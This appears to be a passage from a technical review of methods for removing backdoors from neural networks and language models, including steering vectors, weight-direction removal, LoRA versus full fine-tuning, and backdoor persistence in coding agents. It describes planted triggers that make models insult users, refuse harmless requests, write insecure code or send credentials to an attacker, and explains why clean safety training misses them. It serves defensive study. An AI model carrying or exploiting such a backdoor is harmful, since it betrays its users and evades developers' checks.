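The first 950 steps of gradient descent cut the behaviour's firing rate on clean inputs by almost two thirds but hardly change it on trigger inputs. A developer who tested only clean inputs would see a large improvement. After 220,000 steps, the behaviour still fires on half of the trigger inputs.

Sign steps don't shrink with the gradient, so they cover the same distance in 60 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. That is a very high learning rate. At 0.00001, the same distance would take 600,000 steps.

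A real score usually depends on many bias coordinates, which can move together. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of 4,096 coordinates, with normally distributed weights of typical size 1/64. If each coordinate moves by 0.01 in the helpful direction, which Adam can do in a thousand steps, the score falls by about 0.5. Lowering it by 6 would take about 12,000 steps, which is long for a fine-tuning run but not impossible.

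### What Adam, noise and the rest of the loss change

Adam's running average of squared gradients still includes the larger gradients from early in a run, which makes later steps smaller. With β₂ at 0.999 and a learning rate of 0.1, lowering the bias by 6 would take roughly 550 steps, rather than the 60 needed if every step were the full 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.00001, the gradient would shrink so slowly that each step would stay close to the full learning rate.

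Noise slows Adam much more, because the bias gradient also contains contributions from everything else the model is learning. If these average to zero but have a typical size of 0.1, they dominate Adam's denominator. The gradient from the clean examples then moves the bias by only 18% of the learning rate per step at first, and by less as that gradient shrinks. Lowering the bias by 6 would take about 22,000 steps on average.

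Over so many steps, the noise would also move the bias at random, typically by more than 6. Training reverses upward moves because they make the behaviour fire on clean inputs, but it does almost nothing to reverse downward moves. Noise could therefore help suppress the behaviour in a long run at this learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the random movement would be about 0.001.

Fine-tuning lowers the bias faster if clean inputs occasionally set off the behaviour by mistake. If one clean input in a hundred scores +4 and the rest score −4, gradient descent lowers the bias by 6 in about 12,000 steps instead of 220,000. Backdoored models do seem to make such mistakes. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) reports tests of six backdoors in each of two 4-billion-parameter models. Without the trigger, the planted response appeared on average in 1.25% of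 answers from the Gemma models and 1.9% from the Qwen models. Some of these may be false matches, because the test for most of the backdoors counted any answer containing certain words or phrases, including ordinary ones such as "I do not".

Other parts of the loss can stop the bias from falling further. In the example with all clean scores at −4, firing on clean inputs contributes only 0.018 to the loss, so lowering the bias can reduce the loss by at most that much. Suppose the bias also serves some ordinary purpose, and moving it away from 0 adds b²/200 to the loss. At −6 this penalty is 0.18, ten times the largest possible reduction. The two gradients balance at a bias of about −0.8, where the behaviour still fires on 99.4% of trigger inputs. The optimiser affects how quickly the bias reaches this value, but more training will not move it much further.

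### A constant shift that acts only when the trigger is present

However, a constant shift can produce behaviour that depends on a trigger. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied models that draw conclusions not stated in their training examples. In one case, they trained Gemma 3 12B to choose the risky option in many invented scenarios, without labelling the risky option. The model could then identify itself as a risk-taker.

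In one set of experiments, the team trained a LoRA adapter in the MLP of a single layer and recorded the vectors it added to the layer's output on a training example and on an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Almost all pairs of these vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 in absolute value. The adapter therefore shifted activations along nearly the same line whatever the text, though the size and sign of the shift could vary. A constant vector trained directly did as well as the adapters or better on the three tasks without a backdoor.

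The fourth task did have a backdoor. The model had to choose the risky option if the prompt contained a trigger and the safe one otherwise. The team trained a single vector and added it at the last token before the answer, whether or not the prompt contained the trigger. The model chose correctly on nearly 100% of new examples of the same kind.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the vector changes attention by altering the last token's queries in later layers so that they match the trigger token's key. The last token then attends to the trigger and picks up its value vector, which may already point towards risk. Suppose the last token attends to nine ordinary tokens and the trigger token, each with a score of 0. The trigger gets 10% of the attention. If the vector adds 5 to the trigger's score and nothing to the others, the trigger gets 94%. In a prompt without the trigger, no token has a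 matching key, so the same vector changes little.

To test this explanation, the team restored the original queries at the last token in all layers, and the backdoor stopped working. The team calls this evidence preliminary. The study of the adapter's output vectors also left out the backdoor task, so it does not show that a LoRA adapter learns a constant vector on that task.

The model also failed a broader test of whether it could report that it had a backdoor. Its accuracy was lower than the original model's, and models with LoRA adapters failed too. Training the vector had made the model respond to the trigger in familiar kinds of prompt, but had not given it the wider understanding that the study was testing for. Unlike an ordinary bias, the vector acted at only one token position.

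If a constant vector can direct attention towards a trigger, its opposite could direct attention away and switch the behaviour off, but the team trained its vector on examples that contained the trigger. The gradient for a query bias is a weighted sum of the keys in the training text, and clean text does not contain the trigger's key. Without rotary position encoding, plain gradient descent on clean text changes the trigger's attention score only if the trigger's key overlaps with the clean keys. Overlap in a component shared by all the keys doesn't help, because that component cancels in the softmax. Training a query bias on clean text can therefore change the query on every input without affecting its comparison with the trigger's key, which the backdoor depends on.

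### Subtracting a direction or removing it from the weights

Someone who already knows the trigger can measure how it changes the activations and try to undo that change. Subtracting a constant vector is one way to do this. Another is to edit the weights so that the model can no longer write anything along the trigger's direction. If r is that direction, scaled to length 1, the edit is

W ← W − r rᵀ W

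Suppose the component along r is between −1 and 1 on clean inputs and between 8 and 12 on trigger inputs. Subtracting 10 from every input's component brings the trigger inputs to between −2 and 2, but it also moves the clean inputs to between −11 and −9, so the gap between the two groups stays the same. The edit instead makes the component 0 on both groups, if it covers every matrix that writes to the running vector.

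Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, tried both methods on 33 image classifiers. A backdoor makes these models assign any image with the trigger to a class chosen by the attacker. The team computed the trigger's direction as the average difference between activations for the same images with and without the trigger. The table shows how often the models gave triggered images their original label.

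| Method | Triggered images given their original label |
|---|---|
| No change | 2.1% |
| Vector subtracted at the classification token | 21.3% |
| Vector subtracted at all tokens | 53.8% |
| Direction removed from the weights | 64.7% |

The classification token's final activation determines the predicted class. Removing the direction from the weights also cut the attack's success rate from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. Distortion from the trigger itself may explain some of the remaining errors on triggered images.

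The comparison probably understates what subtraction could achieve, because the team removed the direction throughout the network but subtracted the vector at only one layer, without tuning its strength. However, the test also favours subtraction, because the team subtracted the vector only on triggered images and so did not measure the harm to clean ones. When the team changed all tokens, it also used a different vector at each position in the image, which an ordinary bias can't do.

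Kim and colleagues removed backdoor directions from the weights of most of the middle and later layers of language models. The backdoors made a model insult the user, refuse harmless requests or insert a secret key into code. The attacks' average success rate fell from 99.5% to 1.7% in the Gemma models and from 99.1% to 5.0% in the Qwen models. The team did not test subtracting a constant vector, so these results don't show which method works better in language models.

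The shift might have to be very large. In a Gemma model with the insult backdoor, the trigger moved activations at layer 30 by about 39 standard deviations along the backdoor direction. A constant shift that fully cancelled this would move clean activations just as far the other way, and later layers might not ignore such extreme values. A smaller shift might be enough if the later layers trigger the behaviour only above a threshold.

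Removing a direction can also do harm if the model uses it for something else. When Kim and colleagues removed only the backdoor direction from that Gemma model, the attack's success rate fell to 5.5%, but the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer rose by 14 percentage points. The backdoor direction overlapped with several directions involved in refusing such requests. Their full method, which leaves four refusal directions unchanged, limited the rise to about 6 points. A bias update along the backdoor direction could weaken refusals in the same way.

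*SafeSeek* (2026) describes another method that adds a single backdoor vector to a language model's activations. A positive multiple strengthens the backdoor and a negative one suppresses it. In an informal replication on Llama-2-7B-Chat, subtracting the vector seemed to remove a planted refusal in 95% of cases when judged by its exact wording, but in only 46% when judged by whether useful answers returned. At the layer where the exact wording was rarest, about 70% of the answers were a slightly reworded refusal. A shift can therefore stop a particular output without restoring normal behaviour, and a test that checks only for that output may count the behaviour as removed.

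### Shifts chosen without the trigger

The directions that control a behaviour on clean inputs may differ from those that carry the trigger's signal. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, a model whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during pre-training. A Latin phrase makes the model continue English text in French. In the middle layers, the trigger's signal is orthogonal to the direction that normally distinguishes French.

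A shift away from French in those layers would therefore not change the signal's size. A shift might still work later in the model, where the signal raises the scores of French words. Lowering the scores of all French words there would suppress the backdoor, but it would also suppress French when a user asks for it.

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied the same family of models with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learnt collection. They looked for directions that were active on triggered prompts and set them to zero. Doing this in the running vector at layer 15 cut the rate of switching to French by up to 79 percentage points. Some directions in the outputs of attention layers and MLPs identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but setting them to zero rarely stopped the switch.

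A direction that separates clean prompts from trigger prompts therefore does not always control the behaviour. Likewise, the high AUROC of Anthropic's detector for the "Sleeper Agents" models does not show that shifting activations along the detector's direction would remove the backdoor.

A small course project tested constant shifts on a backdoor modelled on those experiments. It trained Llama 3.1 8B to write insecure code when the trigger was present, then added steering vectors based on secure code, sentiment or the trigger itself. It tested each vector at three strengths on 200 coding prompts with the trigger and 200 without. None of the vectors substantially reduced insecure code on prompts with the trigger, and insecure code seemed to become slightly more common on prompts without it. The strongest shifts made the answers incoherent, and the weakest had almost no effect.

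These results are preliminary because the project tried only a few vectors on one model and used another language model to classify the code as secure or insecure, and those classifications were often wrong. Even the vector based on the trigger failed, so the cause may be how the project built its vectors rather than a general limitation of constant shifts.

Different backdoors may also have enough in common for one shift to affect several of them. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) reports directions that recur across six kinds of backdoor, including backdoors that unlock harmful answers, change whether the model refuses, or alter the sentiment of its answers. Suppressing these directions made attacks less successful, and strengthening them produced the hidden behaviours on prompts without a trigger. The directions also helped detect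 backdoors that were not used to find them.

Someone could therefore install known backdoors, find the shared directions, and use them against a backdoor whose trigger is unknown. According to the paper, the shared directions are not universal, and steering is a diagnostic tool rather than a defence ready for use. Ordinary safety fine-tuning on clean inputs includes no backdoor examples from which to learn these directions, so a bias update would shift activations along them only by chance or because clean behaviour also depends on them.

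## What do experiments on forgetting and backdoor removal show?

Experiments on forgetting and backdoor removal leave it unclear whether training biases and gains helps remove a hidden behaviour. Full fine-tuning, which trains the biases and gains, often removes more of a backdoor than LoRA, which normally freezes them, but the two methods also differ in learning rate and in the rank of their weight updates. Some backdoors survived even when every bias and gain was trainable. In other experiments, updates to the weight matrices seem to have removed a backdoor with almost no contribution from biases or gains.

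### Protecting old tasks with the span rule

Continual learning means training one network on a series of tasks, usually without the data from earlier ones. Each new task tends to damage what the network learnt before, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Someone removing a backdoor wants the model to forget, which is what continual learning methods try to prevent. These methods therefore show which updates leave a network's responses to old inputs intact.

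Saha and colleagues use the span rule for this purpose. After each task, their method, Gradient Projection Memory, passes 100 to 300 training examples through the network and records the activations that each layer receives. It then finds the smallest set of directions that accounts for a chosen share of the activations' squared length, at least 95%. During the next task, it removes the part of each weight gradient G that lies along these directions:

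G ← G − GMMᵀ

Each column of M is one stored direction, scaled to length 1. The team trains with plain gradient descent, so the weights change only along directions that were weak or absent in the old activations, and each layer's output for those activations stays almost the same.

Pham, Vepakomma and Horváth (2026), in *Learning in the Null Space*, build the same restriction into the update itself. Their method, NESS, writes the change to a matrix as

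ΔW = VUᵀ

The columns of U are fixed directions along which the old activations have almost no component, and training changes only V. For an old activation t, Uᵀt is therefore close to zero, and so is ΔW·t. This holds for any optimiser, including Adam, whose ordinary weight updates can leave the span of the activations.

Both teams measured forgetting in image classifiers. For each earlier task, they subtracted the accuracy just after the network learnt it from the accuracy at the end of the series, then averaged the differences. The table gives the results in percentage points. It includes A-GEM, an older method that stores some old examples and adjusts each new gradient to avoid raising the loss on them.

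| Method | Shuffled digits | CIFAR-100 | miniImageNet | Five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Projection Memory, original results | −3 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Gradient Projection Memory, rerun by Pham and colleagues | not tested | −0.3 | −1.4 | −1.2 |
| NESS | not tested | 0.0 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| A-GEM | −14 | −15 | −12 | −12 |

Restricting the weight updates prevented nearly all forgetting. In every test except the one with shuffled digits, each task also had its own output layer, which later tasks could not damage.

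After the first CIFAR-100 task, Saha and colleagues' method had stored 98 of one layer's 2,048 input directions, which accounted for 97% of the activations' squared length. Fine-tuning on one narrow kind of data may therefore leave most of a layer's input directions almost untouched, and a backdoor could depend on any of those directions. More varied data use more directions. After training on five unrelated datasets, the method had closed off 78% of the space available for updates.

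NESS is stricter. In the CIFAR-100 tests, it allowed updates only along directions that each accounted for at most a millionth of the squared length. The network still learnt the new tasks, so networks can store a good deal in directions that other inputs barely use. But these methods force a network to do this, and a backdoor installed by ordinary training may overlap much more with clean activations.

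### Why these methods leave biases and normalisation parameters alone

Saha and colleagues used networks without biases, but most had batch normalisation, which rescales each channel using the mean and variance over a batch of examples, then applies a trainable gain and bias. The team trained these gains and biases on the first task and kept them fixed for all later ones.

Pham and colleagues apply NESS only to weights and apparently freeze the other parameters in the shared part of the network after the first task. They suggest that leaving out biases and batch normalisation may slightly reduce accuracy. They say that including them would need a different technique, which they leave as an open problem.

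Biases are the easier of the two to include, because a bias is equivalent to a weight on a constant input of 1. In the toy layer, suppose t is an old activation to protect and x is the new training activation. With the constant input appended, they become (1, 1, −1, −1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), and with an error signal of 1 the gradient is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). Removing its component along the extended t leaves (0.8, 0.8, 1.2, 1.2, 0.8). With a learning rate of 0.1, the step lowers the output on x by 0.48, compared with 0.5 without protection. The output on t stays the same because the changes to the weights cancel the change to the bias.

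Gains are harder. Considered alone, a gain update leaves the response to an old normalised activation t̂ unchanged only if

W(Δg ⊙ t̂) = 0

This sets one condition per output, so if W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a single old activation can impose 4,096 conditions on 4,096 gains. Usually the only solution is to leave every gain unchanged except where t̂ is zero. Batch normalisation often comes after the linear layer rather than before it, but changing a gain still alters its channel on nearly every old input. Freezing the gains is therefore the simplest way to protect old behaviour.

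Neither team compared networks with frozen and trainable vectors, so these design choices are not evidence that updating biases and gains causes forgetting. Saha and colleagues followed an earlier method in fixing the normalisation parameters and gave no reason for omitting biases. Their results show that a network can learn new tasks and keep the old ones when only its weights change, but not how much forgetting trainable biases and gains would add.

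The A-GEM results suggest that weight updates alone can cause substantial forgetting. The description of the experiments implies that the networks also lacked biases and had fixed normalisation parameters. If so, weight updates caused the whole loss of 12 to 15 points.

### Which parameters change most between tasks

In *Does Continual Learning Equally Forget All Parameters?*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) measured how far parameters move when an image network is trained on one task and then the next, with no protection against forgetting. They averaged the absolute change over each group of parameters. In ResNet-18, the means and variances stored by batch normalisation changed most, followed by the last layer.

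These means and variances are running averages of the activations, so they change whenever the data change, without any gradient update. LayerNorm and RMSNorm compute new statistics for each token, so current language models have no equivalent of the group that changed most.

The trainable gains and biases of batch normalisation changed most in the layers nearest the input. But absolute change is a poor measure of a parameter's influence, since gains are usually much larger than weights. The measurements also do not show which changes cause forgetting.

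A second experiment tested whether changing a few parameters could restore performance on the old tasks. At the end of the series, the team fine-tuned selected parameters for 300 steps on a few hundred stored examples. On a set of pathology images, the best choice was the batch normalisation parameters and the last layer, which make up only 0.127% of the network's parameters. For a network trained by mixing stored examples into each new task, tuning a selected subset raised accuracy from 57.5% to 69.8%, compared with 70.6% when all the parameters were tuned.

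As in the bias-only experiments on language models, tuning a small set of parameters was enough, and the learning rates were high. Zhao and colleagues tried values from 0.03 to 1 on this dataset. But they tuned the network on stored examples of what it had forgotten. A developer who does not know a backdoor's trigger has no such examples, so the result does not show that tuning the same parameters on clean inputs would remove the backdoor.

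### LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

*Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) compares how well full fine-tuning and LoRA remove backdoors from language models used as text classifiers. The backdoors made the models choose one fixed label when the text contained a trigger, either the rare word "mn" or a particular sentence about a 3D film. The attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time before the models were fine-tuned on clean data. The table gives the success rates afterwards, averaged over the two triggers.

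| Model | Vectors trained in full fine-tuning | Film reviews, full / LoRA | Customer reviews, full / LoRA | Grammar judgements, full / LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | biases and gains | 73% / 100% | 35% / 88% | 100% / 100% |
| RoBERTa-large | biases and gains | 12% / 93% | 33% / 99% | 99% / 100% |
| LLaMA | gains | 24% / 100% | 95% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

Full fine-tuning removed more of the backdoor on both kinds of review, but often left much of it. If biases were the main reason full fine-tuning removed more, BERT and RoBERTa should forget more than LLaMA, which has no biases. They did on customer reviews, but on film reviews LLaMA forgot far more than BERT.

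Full fine-tuning on grammar judgements could change every bias and gain in BERT and RoBERTa, yet the attacks still succeeded at least 98% of the time. Any bias updates therefore reached the triggered sentences without removing the backdoor. The backdoors in all three tests came from training on film reviews, and the grammar examples were the least like those reviews, which may explain why training on them removed so little.

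The comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning cannot show what biases and gains contribute, for several reasons:

- LoRA restricted each weight update to rank 8 in BERT and RoBERTa and rank 16 in LLaMA, whereas full fine-tuning had no such limit.
- The learning rate could be anything from 0.00002 to 0.002, whichever made training converge, and under AdamW this rate largely determines how far a parameter moves.
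- Full fine-tuning also trained the word embeddings and all the original weight matrices.
- Luong and Chen took the results for both methods from an earlier paper and did not run a new comparison under matched conditions.

A fairer test, which Luong and Chen did not run, would compare two LoRA runs with the same rank and learning rate, one with the biases and gains frozen and the other with them trainable. They also left out a matching pair of full fine-tuning runs, which would show whether the result depends on how freely the weights can change.

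### Enlarging the LoRA update

Luong and Chen argue that LoRA's updates fail mainly because they are too small and partly because they point in unhelpful directions. Their analysis treats the model as a single linear classifier. On a triggered text, let m be the wrong label's lead over the correct one under the original weights. Let u be the amount by which the LoRA update favours the correct label on the same text. If one multiplies the update by s, the correct label wins when

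s × u > m

If m is 6 and u is 0.5, s must be greater than 12. The theorem assumes that the update helps the correct label on the clean version of the text by more than the trigger can take away. It then estimates the required s from the ratio between the largest singular values of the original matrix and the update. In the BERT and RoBERTa models, the original matrices had much larger singular values than the updates. (The published assumption bounds the backdoor's strength on the wrong side for the proof, but the argument works if one uses its exact strength.)

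A bias on the final label scores could not remove such a backdoor in the same way, because it shifts each label's score by the same amount on every text. A bias large enough to overcome a trigger for the negative label would also turn many clean negative reviews positive. A weight update can favour different labels on different texts, and so can a bias in an earlier layer, through the layers that follow it.

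To test the effect of update size, Luong and Chen multiplied a finished LoRA update for LLaMA by increasingly large factors, without further training. The attack's success rate stayed near its maximum for small and moderate factors, then dropped sharply. At a factor of 128, accuracy on clean reviews also fell. The model has no biases, and if they used LoRA's usual settings, the gains were the same at every factor, so frozen gains cannot have been what kept this backdoor in place. The experiment covers only one combination of model, task and trigger, and a very large update may disrupt the backdoor by damaging the model in general.

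The pair also developed a modified form of LoRA that avoids some of this damage. During training, it randomly drops part of the original weights, so that the update has to learn more of the task. It also penalises updates along the main directions of the original matrices, then enlarges the update in the top three layers after training. In LLaMA, on film reviews, it reduced the attacks' success rate to 2% for the rare word and 12% for the sentence, compared with 34% and 14% for full fine-tuning.

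On grammar judgements, where full fine-tuning had failed, the modified method reduced the rare-word attack's success rate to about 5% in BERT and 6% in RoBERTa. The sentence attack still succeeded 60% and 75% of the time, respectively. The method presumably froze the biases and gains, as LoRA usually does, so at least some backdoors can be removed without training them. The size of its advantage over full fine-tuning is less certain, because Luong and Chen compare the best of several runs of their own method with the earlier paper's figures.

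### Training against one known trigger

Developers can remove a backdoor more directly if they have examples of its trigger. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tested whether removing one backdoor this way also removes others. The experiments used six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, with up to eight backdoors in each. Three unusual words set off each backdoor, making the model switch to French or German, describe something positive or negative, write a fixed sentence, or change to capitals or lower case.

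To remove a backdoor, the team continued training on ordinary web text and inserted the backdoor's trigger into about 1% of the samples, with the normal continuation after it. This taught the model to ignore the trigger. A control run used the same kind of text without triggers. Both kinds of run lasted 20 steps, with 1,024 samples of 4,096 tokens per step.

The control run therefore covered about 84 million tokens of clean text, but it left the backdoors as effective as before. About 200 samples with the trigger were enough to suppress the targeted backdoor. The two kinds of run differed only in these samples, which is good evidence that the backdoors disappeared because of the trigger examples rather than further training in general.

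Some of the other backdoors disappeared too. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the backdoors that changed the case also suppressed the French one. Removing the backdoor that wrote "MY NAME IS BOB" left the French one nearly unchanged. The fixed-sentence backdoors generally survived when the other kinds were removed. These runs removed backdoors that were already in the model, whereas the experiment by Huang and colleagues described earlier installed a second backdoor and then trained it away.

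Bouger and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing how much each removal changed the output of every attention head and MLP on triggered text. When two removals had similar profiles of change, removing one backdoor tended to suppress the other. The comparison reduces the change in each component to a single number, so two removals could look alike even if they moved the activations in different directions. The triggers had the same form, and in Qwen3 and Llama 3 the team installed all the backdoors in the same way. An unknown attacker's backdoor might have less in common with a known one, although the team reports some transfer between backdoors installed at different stages of training.

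The runs were continued pretraining, which normally updates every parameter, so the gains were presumably trainable, but they could hardly have changed. At the learning rate of 0.00003, 20 Adam steps in the same direction change a gain by about 0.0006, too little to alter a gain of 1 stored in bf16. Qwen3 and Llama 3 also have no biases, so in these two families the updates to the weight matrices must have caused nearly all of the removal of the targeted backdoors and the suppression of the others.

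### Backdoors in coding agents

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured whether a backdoor survives the ordinary training that turns a language model into a coding agent (*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*). The backdoor made the model send a file of credentials to an attacker when a particular comment appeared in code. The team then fine-tuned the model for 3,000 steps on successful, harmless coding sessions and trained it for another 150 steps with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for fixing software problems. Neither stage was meant to target the backdoor.

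The table shows how often the attack succeeded in 100 triggered sessions with the comment at a random position. The second column is based on the assumption that the coding models have the same biases as the rest of their families.

| Model | Biases | Before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | queries, keys and values | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | queries, keys and values | 100% | 20% | 20% |
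| Qwen3-Coder 30B | none | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning on clean sessions removed most of the backdoor in all three models. The largest model apparently has no biases to update, yet it lost as much of the backdoor as the smallest, so bias updates are not necessary for this kind of forgetting. The comparison does not show whether they helped in the two smaller models, because the largest model also differs in size and in its mixture-of-experts design. If the team used LoRA with its default settings, the biases would have stayed frozen in the smaller models too.

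The results may differ from those of the control run in the previous experiment mainly because 3,000 updates can change a model much more than 20 can, but the type of data, the models and the backdoors also differed. More fine-tuning of the 7B model on the same sessions could weaken the backdoor further but did not eliminate it, and the success rate rose and fell instead of declining steadily.

Reinforcement learning made almost no further difference when the trigger was at a random position. When the trigger was at the first possible position, the attack's success rate in the 30B model rose from 6% to 12%. With only 100 sessions, this difference could easily be due to chance, and there was no increase in the two smaller models. Zhan and colleagues say that the cause of such increases, and whether they would recur, remain unresolved. The lack of further removal fits the earlier finding that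 reinforcement learning changes parameters much less than supervised fine-tuning. The reward in this experiment also came from fixing software, so clean sessions, which didn't contain the trigger comment, did not directly train the model to stop obeying it.
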